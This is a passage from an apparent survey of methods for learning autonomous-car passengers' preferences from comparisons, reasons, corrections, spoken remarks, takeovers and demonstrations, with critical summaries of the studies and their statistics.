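They also recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, in three groups of 12. Compared with the group that made plain comparisons, the group that rated every feature found it harder to express their preferences (p = .02) and took longer (p = .03). The group that rated every feature and also described the important ones showed no significant increase in difficulty or time. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than rating everything. But it is strange that the third group found the task easier than the second when they had to do more, and differences between such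 small groups may be the reason. The researchers also gave everyone a reward function to work from, so a passenger may find it harder to explain preferences they have never put into words.

### Reasons that set priorities

Software can also use a reason to set how strongly it learns from a choice. In the study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, the person first says whether each of two racing clips is safe, meaning the car stays off the grass. They say which clip they prefer only if both are safe. The reward model learns to predict a probability of 1 for a safe clip over an unsafe one, but only 0.75 for the preferred clip when both are safe. Under the softmax, 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the difference higher, so safety tends to outweigh everything else.

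After 500 questions, the car spent less time on the grass than one trained on plain preferences (p = .0036). It also slowed down for bends, and it scored lower in the game than a car trained on preferences with an "equal" option (p = .0058). In a harder version of the game, the researchers ranked several kinds of danger, with hitting another car at the top.

This approach is better suited to safety than to taste, because the designer decides in advance how much each reason counts. But it doesn't guarantee safety. The car still drove well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but not when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip.

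### Do neural networks benefit from reasons?

When the reward is a weighted sum, a person who names the gap as their reason gives direct evidence about its weight. A neural network may have no such weight, so its designer has to use the answer another way. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict both which path a person prefers for an off-road robot and which reasons they give, such as safe clearance or smoothness. The two predictions share a layer, so the reasons can influence the reward, but nothing forces a path with more clearance to score higher when people say clearance matters.

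They collected 350 comparisons with reasons and trained robots in simulation. Three people then judged the robots' paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the judges preferred each method's paths, at two settings of the learned reward's weight relative to the task. "Smoothing" penalizes learned rewards that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next, and requires no human input.

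| Training | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 68% | 82% |
| Preferences, reasons and smoothing | 67% | 80% |

Reasons made a large difference on their own, but once the smoothing penalty was in place, their only benefit was that the robot kept further from obstacles on average, at both settings. At the higher setting, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 73% of runs with reasons and smoothing together, compared with 82% with smoothing alone. Reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the network from overfitting to a few hundred choices, which the penalty does without people having to explain their choices.

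## What can be learned from corrections, words and takeovers?

Passengers also react to the car's driving without being asked. They grab the wheel, press a pedal, complain or tense up. These reactions take no extra time and come from real situations, but the software has to work out what prompted each one.

### A nudge on the wheel

Suppose the car is about to pass close to some traffic cones and the passenger turns the wheel to steer it away. The software can compare the trajectory it had planned, ξ_R, with the corrected one, ξ_H. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues used a likelihood for such corrections in work on people pushing a robot arm:

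P(ξ_H | w) ∝ exp(w·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²),

where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R). The first term is the reward that the correction gains. The second is the effort it takes, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Combining this with a bell-shaped prior around the current weights gives a simple rule: add ΔΦ, multiplied by a step size, to the weights.

The rule doesn't separate what the passenger wanted from the side effects of the correction. If turning the wheel raises the score for distance from the cones by 0.4 and lowers the score for lane position by 0.3, a step size of 1 changes their weights by the same amounts. The passenger may care about the lane centre as much as ever, but they couldn't avoid the cones without leaving it. After a few such corrections, the car might start to wander on an empty road.

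### Adding a spoken remark

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the passenger explain the nudge aloud, for example by saying "Stay away from the cones!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives the transcript and the change in each feature. It first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the remark, then outputs a suggested change μ in each feature's weight and a confidence m in that change, from 0 to 1.

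The software treats the suggestion as a noisy measurement of how far the weight should move, with variance σ² = ((1 − m)/m)², leaving out a scale factor and a tiny constant. High confidence therefore means low variance. The relevance mark sets a second variance, v, which controls how freely the weight can move at all. It is about 1 for a relevant feature and about one millionth for an irrelevant one. The most probable new weight differs from the old one by

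change = (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/v + 1).

The lane-position weight in the example now hardly changes, because the remark was about cones. For the cone weight, v is about 1, so the change is a weighted average of the correction (0.4) and the language model's suggestion. The table shows the result if that suggestion is 2.

| Confidence m | Share given to the words | Change in cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.49 |
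| 0.5 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1.98 |

A vague remark such as "Be careful" should produce low confidence and let the correction determine the update. The software also caps the suggestion at five times the change in the feature, so a passenger who says "slow down" but only steers can't change the weight on speed.

QuickLAP calculates a distribution over the weights but keeps only its peak as the estimate for the next update. It also starts every update with the same variances, so the estimate never becomes more certain. After twenty good corrections, a slip of the hand can still move the weights as far as it could at the start.

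The method depends heavily on the language model's confidence being accurate, which Abi Nader and colleagues assumed and did not test separately. Their prompt is also ambiguous about whether "never mind the puddles" could lower a weight, because it specifies a change between 0 and 6 but also requires a direction.

### How much the words helped

The researchers first tested QuickLAP on a simulated driver with known weights, who corrected the car four times in each of four road scenes. The driver's remarks ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table gives the mean squared error between the normalised true and learned weights. In the middle column, the words determine only which weights can change.

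| Scene | Correction only | Words select the weights | QuickLAP | Reduction from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The average error fell by 59% across all four scenes. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of over 70%, fits only the two simpler ones. The error was smaller when remarks were clearer, averaging 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

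In simulation, most of the method's performance came from the language model. A version that left the correction out of the formula did about as well as the full method, though the language model still received information about how the correction had changed the features. Without that information, it often failed to connect vague remarks with the right feature.

Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone. Many said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The full method still produced lower errors than corrections alone (p = .040) or words alone (p = .015). Participants also ranked it above both and found it easier to understand than corrections alone (p = .023), but not significantly easier to use.

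The researchers first showed participants the driving they were supposed to teach, so the study tested whether people could communicate a given preference. A passenger who is still working out what they want may give less consistent remarks. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark also took about three to six seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels at least 80 metres. This delay makes a remark more useful for the next set of cones than for the current one, though the researchers expect smaller language models to cut it to under a second.

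### When no feature fits

A passenger's remark can't adjust the right weight if the reward has no feature for what the passenger wants. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a robot to detect that a feature is missing and learn it. The robot estimates the rationality coefficient β from the person's correction. If the correction looks like a poor choice under any plausible weights, the estimate is low, and the robot concludes that its features can't explain the correction.

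It then asks for feature traces, in which the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach a robot arm to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance.

The traces are used to train a neural network that maps the robot's state to a number between 0 and 1. Every earlier state in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. The network learns from these pairs with the same softmax that describes choices between two clips. Further pairs train it to give all the starting states similar scores and all the end states similar scores. The robot then uses the original correction to set the new feature's weight, again as a single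 estimate.

With a real robot arm, this produced rewards closer to the true ones than those learned by a neural network from an equal number of demonstrations. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were significantly better than untrained ones (p < .0001) and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = .096). All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

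Bobu and colleagues mention speed through bends as a feature that passengers might teach, but they did not test the method on a car. A passenger who dislikes following a lorry because it blocks the view could start right behind one in a simulator and drop back until the road ahead was visible. But the distance to the lorry would change along with the view, and the network might learn distance instead of visibility. The researchers had similar trouble with correlated inputs, so they trained on either positions or orientations, but not both.

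A low β can also come from a clumsy correction rather than a missing feature, in which case the robot would ask the person to teach something that doesn't exist. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace. The 2025 calibrated-features method, which asks people to compare two situations on one feature at a time, would probably be easier to use from a car seat.

### Why drivers take over

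Drivers already correct their assistance systems often. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) covers a week of commuting by each of 17 Porsche employees on German roads. The car controlled its own speed, slowing for bends and lower speed limits, while the driver steered. Drivers could override it with the pedals or a lever, and recorded a spoken reason each time. Over 4,334 km they overrode it 3,335 times, or about once every 1.7 minutes.

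With every driver weighted equally, personal preference accounted for 53.7% of the interventions. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations that the system couldn't handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong map or sensor data. Drivers made 2.3% by accident. Software that treated every intervention as a preference would therefore be wrong nearly half the time. For example, it could learn that a driver who braked for a red light prefers to drive more slowly.

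Drivers may have real preferences that the car shouldn't adopt. When drivers changed the speed on straight roads to suit themselves, about 85% of the changes took the car above the legal limit.

Fear is harder to recognise because it can look like a preference for earlier braking. A driver who doubts that the car will brake may brake first and never find out what it would have done, but may stop braking early once they trust the car. The study's drivers already knew the system, so it probably recorded less of this behaviour than a study of new owners would.

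Thirteen of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied with the system in the situations where they hadn't intervened, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. For experienced drivers, not intervening is therefore some evidence of approval. But the effort term in the correction model implies that people tolerate driving they dislike if correcting it isn't worth the trouble. The researchers had also noticed in pre-tests that newcomers needed to get used to the system before they corrected it. Inaction by a back-seat passenger, who has no pedals, is even weaker evidence of approval.

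### Learning a speed for each stretch of road

The Porsche drivers tended to intervene at particular bends but not at similar ones. Schwager and colleagues (2026) therefore had the car learn a speed for each place on a route instead of general reward weights. They tested this in a driving simulator on a moving platform, with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance.

Suppose the car plans to take a stretch at 60 km/h, and the driver accelerates to 70 between the 100-metre and 160-metre marks. People react late, so the software extends the intervention backwards by half its length, up to a limit of three seconds. Here, that moves the start to the 70-metre mark. People also overreact, so the software averages the driver's speed with the car's, giving about 65 km/h, and smooths the result. If the driver accelerates to 70 again on the next trip, the planned speed rises to about 67.5 km/h.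 The software copies changes made with the lever without averaging them.

Participants drove the same 4.5 km rural road with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one.

| Measure (average) | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention active | 55% | 23% |

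All three differences were highly significant, and 40 of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds. However, everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may have improved the adaptive system's results. Some of the fall in interventions was also automatic, because the adaptive system remembered earlier lever settings and the researchers counted only new ones.

Six people gave the adaptive system a lower general rating. Several of them liked its speeds but said it didn't explain its behavior, for example when it drove faster or slower than the displayed speed. The system also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found irritating, and what it had learned was hard to undo.

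The road had no red lights or other traffic situations that required the driver to step in, so the software could treat every intervention as a preference. On a real commute, it would first have to separate preferences from interventions that traffic required. The software also stores only one speed for each place, doesn't record how certain that speed is, and has nothing to apply on a new road. A weight on cornering speed would carry over to other roads, but it wouldn't capture that a driver minds one bend and not the next.

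### Turning a takeover into preferences about the future

Takeovers can also provide training data for a driving policy, a function that chooses the steering and acceleration in each situation. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, train a neural-network policy from takeovers without estimating reward weights, so there is no belief about weights to update.

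Every second, a screen shows the path the simulated car would follow if it repeated its current action for ten steps. If the person expects trouble, they take over. The software records that they prefer their action, a_h, to the car's, a_n, in the current situation. It then assumes that they would have the same preference in each of the next four situations the car was about to reach. Training raises the probability of these preferences under the formula

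P(a_h preferred in s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)])),

where π(a | s) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the policy chooses action a in situation s. This is the softmax for two options, with the policy's log-probability in place of the reward. The policy also learns to imitate what the person did after taking over.

The predicted situations are useful because a good takeover happens before the car reaches danger, so a method that learned only from real situations would get no examples of what to do there. But predicting too far ahead produces false preferences. For example, swerving left may be right when a parked van is ten metres ahead but wrong once the car has passed it. In tests of different prediction horizons, four steps (only 0.4 seconds of driving) worked best.

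Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained the car. After 10,000 steps, during which people controlled the car 29% of the time, it completed 76% of its test drives. The next-best method completed 46%, and human drivers completed 95%. In another test, a trained network replaced the person, and the full method had a success rate of 81%. The rate fell to 36% when the policy only imitated the preferred actions in the predicted situations and didn't learn to avoid the rejected ones.

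The students were told to intervene if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. All three reasons produce the same kind of label, so the policy can't distinguish interventions made for safety from those made for preference. The main measure was whether the car reached its destination, so the results show that it learned to drive, but not whether it matched each student's preferences.

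Cai and colleagues also assume that the person always knows and demonstrates the best action. Ren, Zeng and colleagues drop this assumption in *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which uses 11,162 recorded takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They point out that drivers may intervene too late or unnecessarily. Their software therefore generates alternatives to the recorded driving, some by starting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and others by varying the car's own plans. The alternatives are ranked by a neural network trained partly to give lower scores to the driving that led to takeovers.

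The software replaces the recorded driving as a training example only in the six seconds before a takeover and when an alternative scores clearly higher. This happened about a third of the time. In computer reconstructions of real road scenes, the retrained car avoided collisions and other failures in 81.6% of cases, up from 70.9%. Training the car to copy the drivers directly gave 75.3%. When the researchers let the software replace examples more freely, it replaced 78% of them and the success rate fell by two percentage points.

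*TakeAD* (2025) also turns takeovers into preferences between pairs of actions, because reward functions are hard to infer from takeovers. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) criticises such methods, including Cai and colleagues', for learning only from the period after the takeover, which leaves the car with little safety margin.

### Reading the passenger's mood

A passenger in the back seat can't take over, but a camera might detect that they are unhappy. Mo and colleagues designed a controller to learn from such signals by comparing the average emotion scores of different drives. They tested it without a camera or real passengers, using three simulated passengers, each with an invented emotion formula. For one of the three, Alice, the score is the car's speed.

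After every eight drives, the software selects at most eight informative pairs, discards ties and updates its probability distribution over the weights. Unlike QuickLAP, it keeps the whole distribution, though the controller uses only the average weights to drive.

When learning started from equal weights, the average emotion score improved in seven of the nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility to motion sickness. Each average covers only four test drives, so a single drive can change it a lot. In two of Alice's three cases, the average improved because of one drive, while the other three drives did not improve. Learning took 256 drives for each case, each lasting up to a minute, or up to about four hours of driving in total.

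Real emotions would make learning harder. The software chooses pairs of drives by volume removal with the softmax, which favours nearly identical drives, and it excludes only pairs whose features are almost equal. An invented formula for emotion can still rank two such drives correctly, but a real passenger's mood might differ between them for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

If such events are unrelated to the driving, they act like a lower β, and the software needs more comparisons. Causes that vary with the driving are worse, because more data won't correct the error. Suppose a passenger is tense in heavy traffic, where the car also has to drive slowly. The software will learn that they dislike slow driving, when they may want the car to be even more careful. Paired clips avoid this problem because both show the same traffic. For whole drives, the software could compare only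 those in similar traffic, but it would then have fewer pairs to learn from.

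## When should demonstrations, comparisons and richer answers be combined?

An answer to a question with n possible answers can provide at most log₂ n bits of information. A comparison has two possible answers, so its limit is one bit. If the passenger also names one of seven features as the reason, there are 14 possible answers and the limit rises to 3.8 bits. Six trajectories can be ranked in 720 ways, so a ranking can provide up to 9.5 bits. A demonstration has no fixed limit. Bıyık points out that it shows what the person did at every time step, whereas a comparison shows only one choice between whole trajectories. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible demonstrations, so the limit is 23 bits, and finer steering would raise it.

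Real answers provide much less information. No answer can remove more uncertainty than the car has, which is 1.58 bits for our three equally likely passengers, and errors reduce the information further. Ranking the three manoeuvres in the lane-change example has a limit of 2.6 bits, but with β = 5 it provides about 0.32 bits if the passenger picks a favourite and then the better of the other two. A single comparison of the merge ahead with the merge well behind provides 0.27 bits.

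Bias is harder to notice because it doesn't lower the calculated yield. The belief narrows just as quickly, but around the wrong weights. Effort also matters, because a passenger with a minute could either answer several comparisons or rank one set of six clips.

| Source | Most bits per answer | Effort | Typical bias | What the person must understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 | Watching two clips | Judging a clip by luck | What happens in each clip |
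| Comparison with one of seven reasons | 3.8 | The same clips and one more question | Naming a usual concern, or the nearest feature on the list | What each feature means |
| Ranking of six | 9.5 | Watching and remembering six clips | Guessing the middle places | How all six differ |
| Demonstration | No fixed limit | None, if the car records ordinary driving | Habit, and clumsiness with unfamiliar controls | How to drive the car |
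| Correction | No fixed limit | A quick reaction at the right moment | Overreacting, and changing other features along the way | What the car is about to do |
| Spoken remark | No fixed limit | A few words | Vagueness, or asking for something outside the feature list | How to put the wish into words |

### Feedback as a choice

To combine these sources, the software needs a likelihood for each of them in terms of the same weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a common recipe. They treat every kind of feedback as a noisy choice of one option c from a set C, where each option stands for a trajectory ψ(c):

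P(c | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ψ(c′))),

with the sum running over every option c′ in the set. For a comparison, the set is the two clips. For a demonstration, it is everything the person could have driven. For a turn of the wheel, it is all the corrections the passenger could have made at that moment, and each stands for the planned path bent smoothly through the corrected point. A passenger who can stop the car has two options, which stand for the planned trajectory and for staying put.

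When a passenger makes a spoken remark, the options are the other things they could have said, and each stands for all the trajectories that fit it. Considering these alternatives helps the software avoid taking remarks too literally. For example, a car that never moves would obey "keep away from the lorry", but a passenger who wanted to stay parked would have said so.

Jeon and colleagues don't discuss feature queries, but Basu's formula for reasons also fits the recipe. Naming a reason has the same likelihood as choosing one of seven imaginary trajectories, each better than a common baseline in just one feature, by the amount that the two clips differ in that feature.

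The options in a comparison are known because the car showed the clips, but learning from a demonstration requires an assumption about what else the driver could have done. Suppose someone merges well behind only because a van is blocking the other two manoeuvres. The demonstration then contains no information about their weights, but software that assumes all three manoeuvres were possible would still raise the probability of the defensive passenger from 0.33 to 0.60 at β = 5.

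To combine several pieces of feedback, the software multiplies their likelihoods, each computed with its own option set and β. This assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the weights are known. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of how to respond is also evidence. For example, a passenger who stops the car when they could have nudged the wheel probably disliked the whole plan.

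### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a rough belief and comparisons to refine it. Bıyık and colleagues later developed it further. Given L demonstrations, the starting belief is

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)]) × P(w),

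where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Each comparison then updates this belief by Bayes' rule in the usual way. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 and the coefficient for comparisons to 1, so a given difference in reward counts for fifty times less in a demonstration.

The formula leaves out the denominator of the softmax, which also depends on the weights, and this can distort the belief. If every available trajectory stays close to the lane centre, a demonstration that does so is no evidence of how much the driver cares about staying there. The full softmax cancels such a shared feature, but the shortened formula raises its weight. Subtracting each feature's average over the available trajectories would remove most of the error when β_D is small.

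Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first because the car can't control what they contain. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the car uses it, but the car can choose better questions after seeing it. The argument is sound for a single question. Their proof extends it to a whole series, but choosing questions greedily, one at a time, doesn't guarantee the best series, so a different order could occasionally do better.

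In simulation, learning was consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came before the questions. The test used 100 simulated users, with one ideal demonstration and 15 questions per user on each of four tasks, including driving. Leaving out the demonstration harmed learning much more than changing the order did, especially after only a few questions.

Another experiment measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. One demonstration plus 10 comparisons matched 30 comparisons alone on the driving task, 35 on a simulated lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped throughout on the lander, but only during the first 10 comparisons on the driving task. On the robot arm, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none.

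The researchers attribute the robot arm's result to poor demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for that task. But a computer planner using the true weights generated the demonstrations, so human habits can't explain the result. The missing denominator might be the cause, since using three demonstrations triples any error it introduces.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations alone and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that the robot would learn about equally well from simulated users with either method. Participants thought the robot did the task better when trained with the combination (p < .05) and preferred that method for future use (p < .05), but they didn't find it significantly easier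 (p = .297). When trained only on demonstrations, the robot sometimes never reached for the goal because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

Participants steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Most adults can drive competently, so comparisons may have less of an advantage over demonstrations for driving, at least where skill is concerned.

### When the driver wants a different ride

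Even skilled drivers may not want to be driven the way they drive, so their demonstrations can misrepresent their preferences. Bıyık and colleagues cite the 2017 study of driving style as an example and expect that such imperfect demonstrations can still speed up learning. Their simulations don't test this, because the simulated person used the same weights to demonstrate and to answer.

In the lane-change example, suppose someone merges ahead when driving but wants a defensive ride. With β = 5 for both sources, one recorded merge ahead puts the probability that they are a defensive passenger at 0.10 and a hurried one at 0.60. If they then choose the merge well behind over the merge ahead, the two probabilities are equal again, at 0.26 each. Each recorded merge ahead therefore takes one such answer to cancel. A month of commuting might contain forty of these merges, so the person would have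 to answer forty questions this way to make the two probabilities equal.

If each demonstration were given one-fiftieth of its original weight, all forty merges together would count for less than one answer. This keeps the recordings from outweighing the passenger's answers, but it also loses useful evidence about people who do like their own driving style. The bias is only reduced, because the belief still starts out favoring the wrong preference.

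A more careful model would give each person two sets of weights, one as a driver and one as a passenger, and learn how much the two differ. It would use recordings to learn the driver weights and comparisons to learn the passenger weights. The software could start by assuming that people prefer a somewhat more defensive style as passengers than as drivers, and drop that assumption for anyone whose answers contradict it. Until the passenger had answered a few questions, though, the car would have to rely on averages from other people.

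### How reliable is each kind of answer?

Software often uses the same β for every kind of feedback, although some kinds are much harder to give well than others. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, because the software then treats people's mistakes as evidence of what they prefer.

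Suppose a defensive passenger misjudges two clips and picks the merge ahead over the merge well behind. If the software assumes β = 5, three correct answers to the same question are enough to make the defensive passenger more probable than the middling one again. If it assumes β = 20, ten are needed, because the mistake makes the defensive passenger about 670 times less probable relative to the middling one, and each correct answer can at most double that relative probability.

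If β is too low, the belief narrows more slowly and can also lean toward the wrong weights. Ghosal and colleagues offer a proof that a low value is safe when people never err, arguing that the true weights always remain among those that fit best, but that isn't true in general. A middling passenger correctly prefers the merge just behind to the merge ahead, but a defensive passenger prefers it more strongly, so at any finite β the answer counts as evidence for the defensive type. Other questions can correct this, and the advice to err on the low side still seems sensible.

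The researchers estimated β by giving people known rewards to aim for and measuring how well they did. In simulated navigation tasks, the estimated β worked almost as well as the true β and, when people made many errors, much better than assuming β = 1. Estimating β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were overoptimistic. Ghosal and colleagues report similar results for a simulated self-driving car.

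In a further test of the method, seven people gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the software could choose which kind of feedback to request.

For a car, this kind of calibration has a serious gap because it measures how well people can carry out a driving style they are given, not whether they would want to be driven the way they drive. A skilled driver would get a high β_D, so the software would give too much weight to their everyday driving. It would be better to estimate β_D from how well a person's recorded driving predicts their answers as a passenger.

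Reliability also determines which kind of feedback is more informative. The table gives the expected information, in bits, from comparing the merge ahead with the merge well behind, and from one demonstration in which all three manoeuvres are possible.

| β for both sources | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| No errors | 0.67 | 1.58 |

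Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. An error-prone driver often picks options that reveal little, such as the merge just behind, which all three passengers value equally. A well-chosen comparison leaves such options out.

They conclude that starting with demonstrations is not always the best strategy. This only seems to contradict Bıyık and colleagues, because the two results address different questions. A car that already has a recorded demonstration should use it before choosing its questions, but a car that has to ask for one should first check whether a comparison would be more informative.

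### Letting the car choose the kind of question

*INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, automates this decision. It considers four kinds of request: a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a yes-or-no judgement of one trajectory. It finds the most informative request of each kind, divides its expected information gain by the logarithm of that kind's cost, and picks the request with the highest result. The researchers set the costs at 20, 15, 10 and 5, respectively.

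Because the information is divided by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration that costs twice as much as a comparison has to provide only 30% more information to be chosen. That percentage would change if the designer measured the same costs in different units. Dividing by the cost itself would remove the dependence on units and, if the costs were times, would give the information per second.

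They tested the software on four simulated problems, none of which involved driving. When it ignored costs, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. On a problem where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections first. Jeon and colleagues had also found demonstrations best at the start and comparisons best later. The software asked more yes-or-no questions when it took costs into account.

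Across the problems, *INQUIRE* learned better on average than DemPref or any single kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when every request had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first. The comparison with DemPref is not entirely fair, because the version tested always began with three demonstrations and chose its comparisons by volume removal, while *INQUIRE* used information gain. The simulated teacher also made no mistakes, and the software used β = 20 for every kind of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people would need a separate β for each kind.

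The best kind of question can also depend on the form of the reward. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, Callaghan (2023) compared rewards that contain only weights with rewards that also contain preferred values. A passenger with the second kind of reward might prefer 65 mph and dislike going faster or slower. Software that learned preferred values as well as weights tended to use a wider variety of requests. The software generally learned best when its form of reward matched the teacher's, and the results of an in-person study largely agreed with the simulations.

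A system could use the same approach to decide when to ask for a reason. The car that ten students preferred 74% of the time had asked for a reason after every comparison. In the earlier example, where one clip was faster and roomier, the reason provided less than a third as much information as a new comparison that offered a stark choice between speed and gap. But if giving the reason takes 3 seconds and answering the new comparison takes 15, the reason provides more information per second.

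### Learning from several types at once

*INQUIRE* and DemPref both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. For each situation and action, the network outputs an average reward and a variance that measures its uncertainty. A second network estimates the total reward that can still follow. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood. For stops, the chance that the person intervenes rises as the recent actions fall further short of the best ones.

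Training raises the combined likelihood of all the feedback while keeping the rewards close to a prior. The rationality coefficients and similar settings largely determine how much each type of feedback counts. Someone still has to choose or estimate these settings, although the researchers present it as an advantage that nobody has to weight the types by hand.

The researchers simulated all the feedback in their experiments. On three navigation tasks on a grid, the network scored 100, 100 and 95 when trained on all four types of feedback, and 84, 95 and 78 when trained on the best single type. A score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to the best possible. With all four types, the network had far more feedback to learn from, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 64 pieces of feedback in total, however many types they used.

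| Grid task | Best single type | Best pair of types | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Sparse | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Trap | 75 | 76 | 46 |

Spreading a small budget over four types of feedback was no better than using one good type, and on two tasks it was clearly worse. The best pair of types did well, but it was picked from six pairs after the results were seen, which overstates its performance, and scores varied a lot between runs. A car with limited time to question its passenger would probably do better with two well-chosen types than with every type it can handle.

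Baur and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect assumptions in the software about how reliable people are. The combined network kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and sparse tasks when the software badly overestimated the reliability of comparisons, when the ratings were noisier than assumed, or when the stops followed a different pattern. But when the simulated person's demonstrations were almost random and the software assumed they were nearly perfect, the score fell to 38% of its normal level on the cliff task and 50% on the sparse task.

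In these tests, the network had learned from only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. A single demonstration can do this much damage because its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all its actions, so the software treats it as a long series of confident choices. A car with months of recorded driving would have thousands of such series, so β_D is the most important coefficient to get right.

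## How can the car model preferences that change with traffic?

Suppose a passenger's car slows down to let another car merge, which then drives slowly in front of it. A minute later a second car wants to merge, and this time the passenger would rather speed up and block it. The two situations look almost the same, so a car with a single set of weights for this passenger predicts the same preference in both.

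Let p be the chance that the passenger picks the clip in which the car gives way. The probability of one answer each way is then p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The weights that best fit the two answers therefore make the passenger indifferent between giving way and blocking, although the passenger felt strongly both times. More answers like these only strengthen the conclusion that the passenger has no preference or, if the software also estimates β, that their answers are unreliable.

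Recent systems often still assume that preferences stay fixed. Mo and colleagues state this assumption and mention two ways to relax it: a dynamic model of preferences or a discount on older comparisons. The discount is simpler. If each new answer reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 10%, the car's estimate of the preferences depends on roughly the last ten answers. This could work for tastes that drift over months. But a passenger who turns competitive after a cut-in may calm down long before answering ten questions, and by the next cut-in the discount will have erased what the car learned from the first.

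The passenger could also tell the car how to drive, as in *Drive My Way*. In one of its user studies, people watched clips of the same scene driven under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and judged whether each clip matched the intended style. Across four types of scene, the system followed the instructions better than two other driving systems. With this approach, the car doesn't have to infer the passenger's mood, but the passenger has to notice that it has changed and tell the car, which is demanding when they are already annoyed.

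### A set of weights for each mode

In 2019, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a dynamic model in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* in which the passenger moves between a few preference modes, such as cooperative and competitive. In each mode, the passenger chooses between clips by the usual softmax, using that mode's reward weights. The software never observes the mode directly.

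What has just happened influences which mode comes next. Each mode j has a mode utility, γⱼ·Φ(ξ), which the software computes from the features of the last trajectory ξ. The passenger is more likely to enter a mode with a higher utility, according to another softmax:

sⱼ(ξ) = exp(γⱼ·Φ(ξ)) / Σₘ exp(γₘ·Φ(ξ)).

The reward weights w describe how the passenger wants the car to drive in each mode, and the mode-transition parameters γ describe which events put the passenger in that mode. Basu and colleagues call the pair (w, γ) the reward dynamics. (Their conference paper writes β where Basu's dissertation writes γ.)

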